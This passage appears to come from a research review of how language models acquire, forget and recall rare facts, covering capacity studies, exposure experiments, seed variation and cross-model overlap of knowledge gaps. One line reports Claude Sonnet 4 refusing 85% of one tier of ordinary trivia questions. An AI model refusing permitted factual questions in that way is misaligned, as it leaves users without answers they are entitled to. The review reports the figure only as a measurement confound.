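Capacity fell much further when useful text was scarce. In one experiment, seven of every eight training tokens were junk. When each useful fact still got 100 exposures, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they had without the junk. With 300 exposures they stored three times less than the same junk-free baseline, and with 1,000 exposures 1.3 times less. Putting a marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. If this carries over to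 web text, a model is more likely to learn a rare fact from a site it has come to associate with useful information than from a little-known council site.

Other estimates of capacity differ a good deal. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data in *How much do language models memorize?* and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8. The number of bits per parameter depends on the architecture and on what the model has to store, so it is a poor guide to how many facts a commercial model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

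A large model that lacks facts about Tierhan probably has room to store them. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. That is enough for about 290 million of their biographies, not counting names. Real models also need their weights for grammar, code and much else, but the more obvious shortage is in how often Tierhan appears in their training data.

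Experiments that mix invented facts into ordinary training text give similar results. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), the accuracy of models with 360 million parameters on multiple-choice questions about such facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Large models must need fewer, since BLOOM-176B answered a quarter of TriviaQA questions that had only about ten relevant documents. Some of those answers may have been guesses, and Kandpal and colleagues' linker may have missed some mentions, but these are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

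### Known exposures in real text

Invented biographies are tidy, and each is about one person. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used more natural text. They trained 12 models on English Wikipedia, at three sizes (170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters) and four training lengths (one, two, four and six passes). Before training, they labelled the entities in every passage, including indirect mentions such as "the team" or "his hometown", so researchers can look up which training steps included a given entity.

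Of several predictors of the models' accuracy on PopQA, the best was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. It did better than Wikipedia page views and counts for either entity alone. Larger models were more accurate on facts with at least 100 such passages, but size made little difference below that. Mallen and colleagues found something similar using page views. Here all the models were trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain this pattern, although the largest model is tiny by current standards.

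Gottesman and colleagues also checked the 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps to see which facts it had learned or forgotten. It learned about 8% of facts that appeared in one to ten passages, and it forgot about 5% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Both learning and forgetting were more common for frequent facts. How often a fact appears therefore affects how likely a model is to know it at the end of training, but does not determine whether it will.

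### How a model gains a fact and loses it again

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a small model as it learned invented biographies. The model first learned which answers were common overall, such as which universities appeared often. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a long plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the requested detail. When the researchers gave a new model attention patterns from one already past this stage, the plateau disappeared.

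Skewed data shortened the plateau, because a few frequently mentioned people were enough for these patterns to form. The model still learned facts about the least-mentioned people most slowly. As soon as it could recall facts about people in its training data, it also began giving overconfident answers about people who were not in it. The singleton bound shows that such errors must occur.

The clearest measurements of the effect of individual exposures come from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They resumed pretraining OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

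Each exposure immediately raised the probability of the right answer, and the gain then faded. It shrank roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure removed about the same share of the initial gain. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but models that had already trained on more text did not gain more. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases but were forgotten faster, and the two ended up at similar levels. The two genealogy copies of Tierhan's library history would probably help a model about as much as two paraphrases, at least on this timescale.

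Chang and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate how long a gain takes to disappear completely, which they call the learnability threshold. They hypothesize that if mentions of a fact are further apart than this, the model never learns it however long it trains, because each gain is gone before the next arrives. The threshold depends on the training set-up, and their estimate of it was dozens of times shorter with batches one-sixteenth the size.

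A fact that appears on only one page gets no second exposure to reinforce it. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested this case by training 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch. At step 200 of 9,536, some models saw a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real person mentioned four times in the rest of the training text. Others saw a similar passage about an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, and the rest saw random characters or no inserted text. Fifty steps later, models that had seen either person's passage predicted that passage measurably better than models that had seen the other person's. By the end of training, the researchers could not detect a difference.

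This is good evidence that the effect of the Harrington passage faded, because the final test could have detected an effect smaller than the original one. It is weak evidence for the Nicol passage, because the final test would have missed even an effect as large as the original. The passages also appeared very early in training, whereas the effect of a passage seen in the last hundred steps would have had little time to fade.

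Extra training on a rare subject does not reliably fix the problem. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models were given continued pretraining on documents about chosen entities. Where the original training text had rarely mentioned an entity, the gains were small and short-lived, and the models never learned some of these entities at all. However, a model can partly retain a fact it no longer recalls. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that was taught one fact after another through repeated statements. Facts that it could no longer give in answer to questions had kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability.

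### What this predicts for two models trained on one corpus

None of these studies compared which rare facts two models had learned, so the following predictions are inferences. Two models trained on the same corpus should both lack the arbitrary facts it leaves out, though either might guess one correctly. Both should have learned most facts it repeats thousands of times, if they are large enough. The overlap is uncertain for facts mentioned once or a few times. The singleton bound gives a minimum for each model's total errors, and capacity limits how many facts it can store, but neither determines which singletons a model will learn.

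There are reasons to expect two models trained on the same text to miss the same facts. Both see each fact the same number of times and in the same wording, and Gottesman and colleagues found that, among frequent facts, the text named both entities explicitly more often for those their model got right than for those it got wrong. The order of the text is a reason to expect different gaps. Developers shuffle their data, so the page about Tierhan might come in the first week of one run and on the last day of another. If forgetting follows the curve that Chang and colleagues measured, the model from the second run is more likely to know where she was born.

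Architecture may add to the differences between models, since a design choice that makes no difference for common facts can affect rarer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models built like Meta's LLaMA stored as much as GPT-2-style models when trained with 1,000 exposures per fact. With 100 exposures, the GPT-2-style models stored up to 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA-style ones.

To tell whether the corpus or the shuffling determines which rare facts a model learns, it is more useful to count the facts two models both know than the facts they both lack. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 facts that appear on one page each, and two models each learn 100 of them. If only the corpus matters, both learn the same 100 and both lack the other 900. If only the shuffling matters, they have about ten learned facts in common and both lack about 810. The number they both lack is high in either case, so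 it is weak evidence of the cause.

### Same corpus, different random seeds

The direct test is to train several models on the same corpus, changing only the random seed (which sets the initial weights and the order of the data), and compare which rare facts each model knows. No published study appears to have done this, although suitable models exist.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All were trained on the Pile, an open English corpus of about 300 billion tokens. On multiple-choice tests, including school science questions, agreement between models with different seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), even though accuracy barely varied. Two models with the same score can evidently differ on many questions, but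 these tests mostly cover common knowledge and reasoning, and kappa counts agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) took five of the ten seeds and measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. During training, the models became more alike on frequent tokens but ended up further apart on infrequent tokens than they had been before training started. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest did not.

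This suggests that rare facts may also vary between seeds, and that the variation may shrink in larger models. But an infrequent token can be an unusual word in a sentence that states no fact. Two models can also give different probabilities for a birthplace when neither has learned it, so divergence on rare tokens does not show that one has learned a fact the other hasn't.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives similar evidence about memorised passages. The researchers removed chosen passages from the training data and trained again, and the new models could still complete some of them word for word. When they repeated the training, the number of such passages stayed fairly stable, but the overlap between runs was not very high. The data seem to determine roughly how many passages a model can complete, while chance strongly affects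 which ones. Rare facts could behave the same way, although these were passages that the researchers had tried to remove.

Running the missing test on PolyPythias would take fairly little work. Kandpal and colleagues have already counted the relevant documents in the Pile for TriviaQA questions, so somebody could put the questions with one to ten documents to all ten models of a given size. The main difficulty is that small models answer so few questions correctly. Pythia-1.4B, more than three times the size of the largest PolyPythias model, answered only 8.7% of PopQA questions correctly in Gottesman and colleagues' evaluation. With so few correct answers, lucky guesses could hide any real differences between the models. Comparing the probability that each model gives to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones would be more sensitive. Larger models would be better still. Van der Wal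 and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but the models' creators had not released the checkpoints.

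## Comparisons across models: do they miss the same facts?

Existing comparisons of what models know about rare facts use models from different developers, so training data, size and design all vary at once. These comparisons can show how much the models' gaps overlap, but not why. The largest, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz et al.), tested five open-weight models on 791,060 facts. Its data support the title's claim that ignorance is shared, but the evidence that knowledge is private mostly reflects how few of the facts any of the models knows.

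### One question bank, five models

The facts come from the July 2025 version of Arabic Wikipedia and mostly concern Arab culture. GLM-5.2, which was not one of the five models tested, wrote a question about each fact in Arabic and another in English. The tested models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. Each model answered every question eight times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.

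Aijaz and colleagues labelled a fact "known" to a model if at least 75% of the model's valid answers were correct, "weak" if at least 25% were, and "unknown" otherwise. With eight valid answers, a fact is known if six or more are correct, weak if two to five are, and unknown if one or none is.

Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of unknown facts, 93.0% in Arabic. gpt-oss-120B had the lowest, 67.2% in English, and its rate in Arabic was 75.2%. Even among the tenth of facts with the most page views, each model's rate was at least 58%.

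The researchers then compared the nine pairs of models from different families using Jaccard overlap. For unknown facts, this is the number of facts both models lack divided by the number at least one of them lacks. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and from 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

Some disagreement between models is only noise from random sampling. To measure this noise, the researchers tested Gemma-4-12B a second time on 5,004 facts. The unknown sets from its two runs overlapped by 0.98, and the known sets by 0.87. Different models overlap with each other almost as much as one model does with itself on unknown facts, but much less on known facts.

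### What chance alone predicts

Two models that each lack most of the facts tested will share many gaps, even if their gaps are independent. Suppose model A lacks 750 of 1,000 facts and model B lacks 850. If the gaps are independent, B lacks on average 85% of A's 750 missing facts, or 637.5. At least one model lacks 750 + 850 − 637.5 = 962.5 facts. The overlap between the unknown sets, measured as the facts in both sets divided by the facts in either, is therefore 637.5/962.5, or about 0.66. For the known sets, B knows 15% of A's 250 known facts, or 37.5, and at least one model knows 250 + 150 − 37.5 = 362.5, so the overlap is only about 0.10.

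In general, if the two models' unknown rates are *u* and *v*, the overlaps expected by chance are

unknown sets: *uv* / (*u* + *v* − *uv*)

known sets: (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) / (1 − *uv*)

Two unrelated models would thus appear to miss the same facts but know different ones. The table shows how this pattern changes with the relationship between the same two models.

| Relationship between A and B | Facts both lack | Facts both know | Overlap of unknown sets | Overlap of known sets | Correlation |
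|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As different as possible | 600 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Independent | 637.5 | 37.5 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Moderately alike | 700 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| A knows everything B knows | 750 | 150 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In the last row, B knows no facts that A doesn't, but their known sets still overlap much less than their unknown sets do because A knows more facts.

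The correlation column does not depend on whether one counts known or unknown facts. If *p* is the share of facts that both models lack, the correlation is

(*p* − *uv*) / √(*u*(1 − *u*)*v*(1 − *v*))

If every fact is either known or unknown to each model, two models' gaps are exactly as correlated as their knowledge. With each model's total fixed, every additional fact that both lack means one additional fact that both know, so swapping "known" and "unknown" doesn't change the numerator of the correlation coefficient. The denominator doesn't change either, because it is symmetrical in the two.

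The weak label makes this equality approximate for the real data. Weak facts make up about 4% of Gemma-4-31B's results in Arabic and about 10% of gpt-oss-120B's, and they belong to neither the known nor the unknown set. They are also less stable. Only 59.6% kept their label in the retest, compared with 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known ones. Some of the low overlap between known sets must come from facts that one model answers reliably and another only sometimes.

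Aijaz and colleagues report chance baselines themselves. In Arabic, unknown sets overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as chance predicts, and known sets 5 to 12 times as much. They accept that by this standard models share knowledge more strongly than gaps, but argue that raw overlap matters for reusing one model's list of gaps with another. That is a fair practical point, but it does not show that knowledge is specific to each model. The ratios aren't a neutral measure either, because an overlap of 0.66 cannot double, while one of 0.10 can grow tenfold.

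The retest figures also overstate the maximum possible overlap between two models when their sets differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B knows at most 7% of the Arabic facts and gpt-oss-120B about 14.6%, so their known sets could not overlap by more than 0.48 even if gpt-oss knew everything Llama did. The overlap between their unknown sets must be between 0.68 and 0.81, and would be 0.71 by chance alone, so we can learn very little about the two models from that high overlap.

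### How strongly the gaps are related

The unknown overlaps in Arabic exceeded chance by 0.07 to 0.29. The largest excess must belong to gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B, because the other pairs' unknown rates don't allow an excess that large. These two models lacked 75.2% and 74.8% of the facts, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.60. Adding the excess of 0.29 gives an actual overlap of about 0.89, which corresponds to a strong correlation of roughly 0.77.

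Qwen lacked 75% of all facts, but about 94% of the facts that gpt-oss lacked. It got 25% of all facts right at least a quarter of the time, but about 83% of the facts that gpt-oss got right that often. Knowing that one of these models can answer a question is therefore more informative about whether the other can than knowing that it can't.

Aijaz and colleagues also tested how well the facts unknown to one model predict those unknown to another, in both directions for all nine pairs and in both languages. Of the facts unknown to the first model, 76% to 99% were also unknown to the second, and these shared gaps made up 79% to 99% of the second model's gaps. A rule that labeled every fact unknown would also score well, because most facts are unknown. The predictions beat that rule by 4 to 22 percentage points, with the largest gains between gpt-oss and Qwen. The small gains are partly due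 to limited room for improvement, since no prediction can beat the rule by more than seven points where 93% of facts are unknown.

Within the Gemma family, the larger model, Gemma-4-31B, knew 12.9% of the facts in Arabic, about twice the 6.5% that Gemma-4-12B knew, but it still lacked 83.1%. The smaller model lacked 98% of the facts that the larger one lacked, compared with about 88% of all facts. The sets of facts the two models knew had an overlap of 0.40 in Arabic. Given the sizes of these sets, this means that the larger model knew about 85% of what the smaller one knew. In English, where the overlap was 0.50, it knew about 90%. Some of the remaining 10–15% is sampling noise, so the smaller model knows little that the larger one doesn't.

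### Facts that are harder for every model

The chance baseline treats all facts as equally hard, but some are easier than others. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of knowing each of 200 easy facts and a 5% chance of knowing each of 800 hard ones, and that the two models' successes are independent within each group. Each model then knows 200 facts, and both know about 130 of the same ones. Their successes have a correlation of 0.56, although the models share only which facts are easy.

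In this example, the models would each know about 40 of the hard facts but share only two of them. Models could therefore have almost no knowledge of the rarest facts in common, even though their overall results are strongly correlated. Testing this would require measuring overlap separately among facts of similar corpus frequency. Aijaz and colleagues give unknown rates for each tenth of the page-view ranking, but they give overlaps only for the whole bank. Page views would also be a crude way to sort obscure facts.

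The researchers attribute the shared gaps to a lack of these facts in common web text. That is hard to reconcile with the source of the questions, because they describe its facts as routinely included in open training recipes. A multilingual model is more likely to have seen many of them a few times than never. The researchers also suggest that models learn different facts from sparse mentions because training varies from run to run, but these results can't be used to test this because none of the five models is a rerun of another.

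### Errors that look like shared gaps

When every model answers the same questions, a flaw in a question or its answer key can make all the models appear to lack a fact they know. Suppose the answer key for the question about Nuala Tierhan's birthplace accepted only "Sligeach", the Irish name for Sligo. A program that compares text would reject "Sligo" from every model, even though it is correct.

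Aijaz and colleagues met this problem in a pilot, where adding alternative names to the answer key raised the number of known facts in English from 6 to 30 out of 200. The full study used alternative names from Wikipedia and from GLM-5.2. Other models then regraded more than 1,000 answers from each of four models, and their grades suggest that the grading program was wrong on 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, mostly because it rejected correct ones. It appears to have wrongly rejected 10.7% of gpt-oss-120B's answers, a large share given that the model knew only about 14.6% of the Arabic facts.

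The answers seem sound. In a check of 1,500, none contradicted the Wikipedia sentence behind it, although in 12.1% that sentence did not fully settle the answer. The true unknown rates are probably somewhat lower than reported, and any errors that affect all models alike make the correlations too high. These errors are unlikely to explain a correlation as strong as the one between gpt-oss and Qwen.

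The unknown facts may be missing from the weights or only hard to elicit. The models almost never gave the right answer in any of eight attempts, but repeating one question is a limited test. The results also cover only one cultural domain in two languages. Other subjects may have a different mix of easy and hard facts, and closed models may have gaps of their own.

### Rare facts in closed models

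In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI set out to estimate how many parameters closed models have from the number of obscure facts they know. Li put 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty to 201 models, including closed ones, from 27 companies and research groups. Of these questions, 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work or connections, and 557 ask for facts from Wikidata, such as the year a museum opened.

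Li compared models' knowledge of rare facts using the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers, measuring the overlap between the sets that two models answered correctly. Among 15 leading models, those from the same company overlapped more than those from different companies. Across a wider range of pairs, though, the amount of overlap was largely similar for the two groups. Overlap in correct answers could not distinguish models that share weights from independently trained models of similar strength. If each independently trained model knew different rare facts, the distinction should have been easy to make. Agreement on wrong answers distinguished them much better.

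Base rates distort the comparison here too, but in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on the whole test and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%. If two unrelated models had those scores, the sets of facts they knew would overlap by about 0.68, and the sets they didn't know by about 0.10. Judging by raw overlap alone, one would conclude that the models share most of what they know but little of what they don't.

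The choice of questions also favoured agreement between models. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing strength. Fifth-tier questions were those that Kimi K2.5 answered correctly but the weaker Qwen3 235B did not, and sixth-tier questions were those that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly but Kimi K2.5 did not. Li removed about 15% of candidate questions as probably ambiguous because a weaker model answered them correctly and a stronger one did not. Many no doubt were ambiguous, but the same result would occur if the weaker model had happened to learn a fact that the stronger one missed, so this step removed some of the best evidence of private knowledge.

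The results for the computer scientists are more informative. On average, about 31% of 140 models recognised a given researcher. If the models' knowledge were unrelated, nearly every researcher's rate would fall between about 24% and 39%. Many of the models are closely related, but treating them as only 27 independent models would still give a range of about 14% to 49%. The actual rates ran from 0% to 100%. Researchers with fewer than 100 citations averaged 7%, and those with at least 10,000 averaged 59%.

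Citations and the h-index, another measure of a researcher's citations, together account for only about 35% of the variation in recognition rates. Researchers associated with a very popular software tool, or with a Wikipedia page of their own, had recognition rates of at least 86%, whatever their citation counts. Researchers with common East Asian names had about half the recognition rate of those with distinctive names.

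The results for institutions and places support the same conclusion. For the most prominent entities, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Journals' founding years were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest, and towns' were harder. Li attributes this to how often web text states the fact, since a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one article. This explanation fits Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, but Li did not count documents, so it remains an inference.

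Li's scoring counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge, so two cautious models that refuse the same questions can appear to have the same gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

*Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions in the first version of the work as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. Removing these and correcting a scoring error lowered the estimated size of the largest closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the release had been premature. The revised version drops 89 questions and gives wide ranges for model size.

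The revised paper shows that a wrong reference answer can look like a gap in what models know. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017. After Li corrected a handful of answers like this one, all five affected questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth. They had been in the seventh tier because none of the six sorting models was marked correct, though some of those models had known the answers.

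A more robust finding is that, among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew hardly any more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this finding on the original data in several ways, and it held each time. A new model therefore probably has about as many gaps as an older one of the same size, but not necessarily the same gaps.

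### How much other models can fill in

Pooling models' answers is a practical way to test whether their gaps coincide. Pan and colleagues pooled answers from 32 open and closed models. Each of their 1,094 questions has two answers because reliable sources disagree, and a response counts as complete only if it gives both. The best single model, Kimi K3, gave complete responses to 52.4% of the questions. Taking the best response to each question from any of the 32 models raised this to 81.2%.

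The other models completed about 315 of the 521 questions that Kimi K3 left incomplete, and no model completed the remaining 206. If the models had failed independently, at their actual rates, we would expect fewer than one such question. The gaps are therefore strongly related, but they differ enough that asking more models helps. The pooled score is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of 32 attempts at each question, chosen using the answer key.

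Pooling models helps much less with the Arabic facts. The overlap between gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B implies that choosing the better model for each question would cut the share of unknown facts only from about 75% to 71%. This estimate pools two models rather than 32, and the Arabic facts are harder than the ones Pan and colleagues used.

Their results also suggest that some gaps are common to all the models because the models most often leave out the answers that the web mentions least. The researchers couldn't search the models' private training data, so they counted the documents supporting each answer in an open collection of web pages. When the count for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher, the rate of complete responses was 15 points higher.

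### Subjects that models choose for themselves

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) compared models in a very different way, and its result seems at first to contradict these findings. GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote an encyclopedia from memory. Each model began with an article on Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who directed wartime research, and marked links to other subjects. It then wrote articles on those subjects and kept following links in the same way. Of all the subjects in the first 120,000 articles by each model, only 7.3% appeared in all three encyclopedias.

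The models' encyclopedias all shared 20,417 of about 280,000 subjects, which made up 17% of each encyclopedia. Roughly 220,000 subjects appeared in only one. The encyclopedias also differed when the researchers confined them to a topic such as ancient Babylon or the US civil rights movement, with an average overlap between two models of around 0.2.

Saeed and Razniewski interpret the 7.3% as a real difference in knowledge. They cite earlier experiments in which changing the starting subject altered a model's output about as much as a simple rerun did, while differences between models were much larger. The choice of starting subject therefore probably doesn't explain the low overlap. But a model can consistently link to the same entities and still know about others.

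The procedure magnifies such habits because an early link to one physicist rather than another leads to different colleagues, universities and discoveries, and the differences multiply with each round. Each model also judged which linked subjects deserved an article. The comparison stops at 120,000 articles, but GPT-5-mini went on to write about a million, so a subject missing from its first 120,000 may have come later.

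There is no obvious chance baseline, because nobody knows how many subjects a model could have chosen. If there were five million and each model picked 120,000 at random, only about 70 would appear in all three encyclopedias. The real figure is almost 300 times higher. So 7.3% is clearly not low compared with chance, although models don't choose at random and all three started from the same article.

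The subjects that all three models chose are mostly well documented. Wikipedia covered 94% of a sample of them, compared with 71 to 72% of subjects sampled from each encyclopedia separately. The models therefore overlap on a core of familiar subjects but differ in which of the more obscure ones they cover, as one would expect if they had far more obscure subjects to choose from than they could cover.

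A model could know where Nuala Tierhan was born but never write about her because none of its articles linked to her, or it could write a fluent article about her and invent every detail. Testing whether the 7.3% reflects missing knowledge would require choosing subjects that appear only in GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, writing questions about them from independent sources, and asking all three models those questions.

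## Tests of whether a rare fact is missing or only hard to recall

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for Nuala Tierhan may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it and failed to recall it. Two teams tried to distinguish these cases in 2026 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that the strongest models store almost all the facts it tested but often fail to recall them. The other concluded that its models had never stored most of the obscure facts they got wrong.

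### The case for failed recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

The researchers tested 13 models on each fact in two ways. To test encoding (whether the weights store the fact), they gave the model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to continue the text or answer a question about the missing detail. For the band Love and Money, the model saw the names of the other three members and had to supply the bassist. To test recall, the researchers asked four new questions without the source text. Two were direct questions about who the bassist was, and two were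 reverse questions about which band Paterson had formed.

Each model answered every question eight times. A model counted as encoding a fact if more than half its answers were right on either encoding task, and as knowing the fact if more than half were right on each of the four fresh questions. Many models can write out their reasoning before answering, which the researchers call thinking. The researchers turned thinking off for the encoding tasks, so that a model could not reason its way to the answer, and ran the fresh questions both with and without it.

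| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4% | 26.9% | 19.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
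| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |

(The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because they leave out a few facts that a model had not encoded but got right with thinking.)

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. The difference between popular and rare pages was also mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the rare ones. Thinking reduced this recall gap from 21 points to 12.5.

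In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that the encoding test measures something about what a model stores. It is not conclusive, because if a model can infer a fact from the source text, it may also be able to infer it by thinking.

### The case for missing knowledge

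Aijaz and colleagues rejected the objection that their models had learned the Arabic Wikipedia facts and just could not produce them. Their reason was that for 91 to 98% of the facts they had labelled unknown, none of a model's eight answers was right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unknown label already allowed at most one right answer in eight. The figure mainly shows that few of these facts had exactly one right answer.

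Their tests of reasoning are more informative. On a sample of 150,001 facts, the researchers raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from low to high, which increased its average reasoning from 73 tokens to 1,420. The share of facts the model knew rose only from 11.5% to 16.1% in Arabic and from 21.2% to 22.9% in English, where the highest setting did slightly worse than the middle one. Turning reasoning on in Gemma-4-12B raised its share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

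At the high setting, gpt-oss-120B hit its token limit before finishing its reasoning in 48.9% of attempts. These cutoffs might hide some successes, but probably not many. When the researchers gave Gemma-4-12B a higher token limit on 6,000 questions where it had run out of tokens, it ran out again on about half of them, and only 1.3% became known.

At the low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120B did not know 88.5% of the facts in Arabic, so a gain of 4.6 points means that extra reasoning recovered a net 5% or so of those unknown facts. That is close to the recovery rate from thinking for WikiProfile facts that models had not encoded, and far below the 40 to 65% for encoded ones. The comparison is rough because even the low setting includes some reasoning, but most of the Arabic facts behaved like facts the model had never stored.

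### Why the two results differ

The two teams tested different facts on different models, and they set different standards for knowing a fact.

| | WikiProfile | Arabic Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150, chosen as likely to be in models' weights | 791,060, mostly about Arab culture |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Five open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters |
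| Source text | Supplied in the encoding test | Never supplied |
| Fresh questions about each fact | Four, two in each direction | One in Arabic and one in English |
| Standard for knowing | More than half right on each of the four | At least 75% right |

The choice of facts probably matters most. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Their finding that encoding is nearly complete therefore applies to well-documented facts. Even their "rare" facts, which come from pages with few views, are less obscure than Tierhan's birthplace. Each was in a page's opening summary, which other sites are more likely to repeat than a detail further down.

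Model size also helps explain the difference. Even on these relatively easy facts, Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23% and Gemma 3 4B failed to encode 57%. Models of similar size, such as Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, may well never have stored many of the more obscure Arabic facts.

WikiProfile's definition of recall also makes failures look more common than they would be in ordinary use. A model fails if it misses any one of four questions, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 got both direct questions right for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions right for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If only the direct questions counted, it would have about half as many recall failures. The encoding test is more lenient, since a model only has to succeed at one of two tasks.

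Nobody appears to have run the encoding test on the Arabic facts. It would be fairly easy, because the fact bank includes the sentence that supports each answer. If gpt-oss-120B could complete most of those sentences when given the text before the answer, the case that it lacks the facts would be much weaker.

### Could the source text give the answer away?

Suppose the history of Tierhan's library begins with her return to her home county to design a library in a village outside Sligo. A model that had never seen the page could guess her birthplace from this opening, and the encoding test would wrongly count the fact as stored.

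Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. They used a model to select the facts and told it to reject cases like the airline Airlink, where the text places the headquarters in Johannesburg and the answer is South Africa. But the same instructions describe "tennis player" as an excellent choice after a passage that calls someone "a British professional". A model could guess that without knowing anything about the person. Some similar cases may have got through the later checks.

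Guessing probably can't explain most of the result, though. On the least-viewed pages, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts and directly recalled about 60%. If it had stored only the facts it recalled, it would have needed to work out about 86% of the others from the source text. That is hard to believe, because many answers, such as the name of Love and Money's bassist, can't be inferred from the rest of the passage.

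A smaller amount of guessing could still distort the comparison between popular and rare pages. Guessing raises the encoding score only for facts a model has not stored, and rare pages should have more of those. The real gap in encoding is therefore probably larger than 5 points, and some of the 21-point gap in recall probably comes from missing knowledge. Running the encoding test on facts from after a model's training data ends would be a good check, because every right answer would have to come from inference or luck.

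### What eight wrong answers can prove

If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each attempt, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is (1 − *p*)^8, which is 43% when *p* is 10% and 92% when *p* is 1%. Eight failures make it unlikely that the model often answers correctly, but they are only weak evidence that the answer is missing from its weights.

More attempts would not fully solve this problem for Aijaz and colleagues, because they used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. If the right answer begins with a discarded token, the model cannot produce it in any number of attempts.

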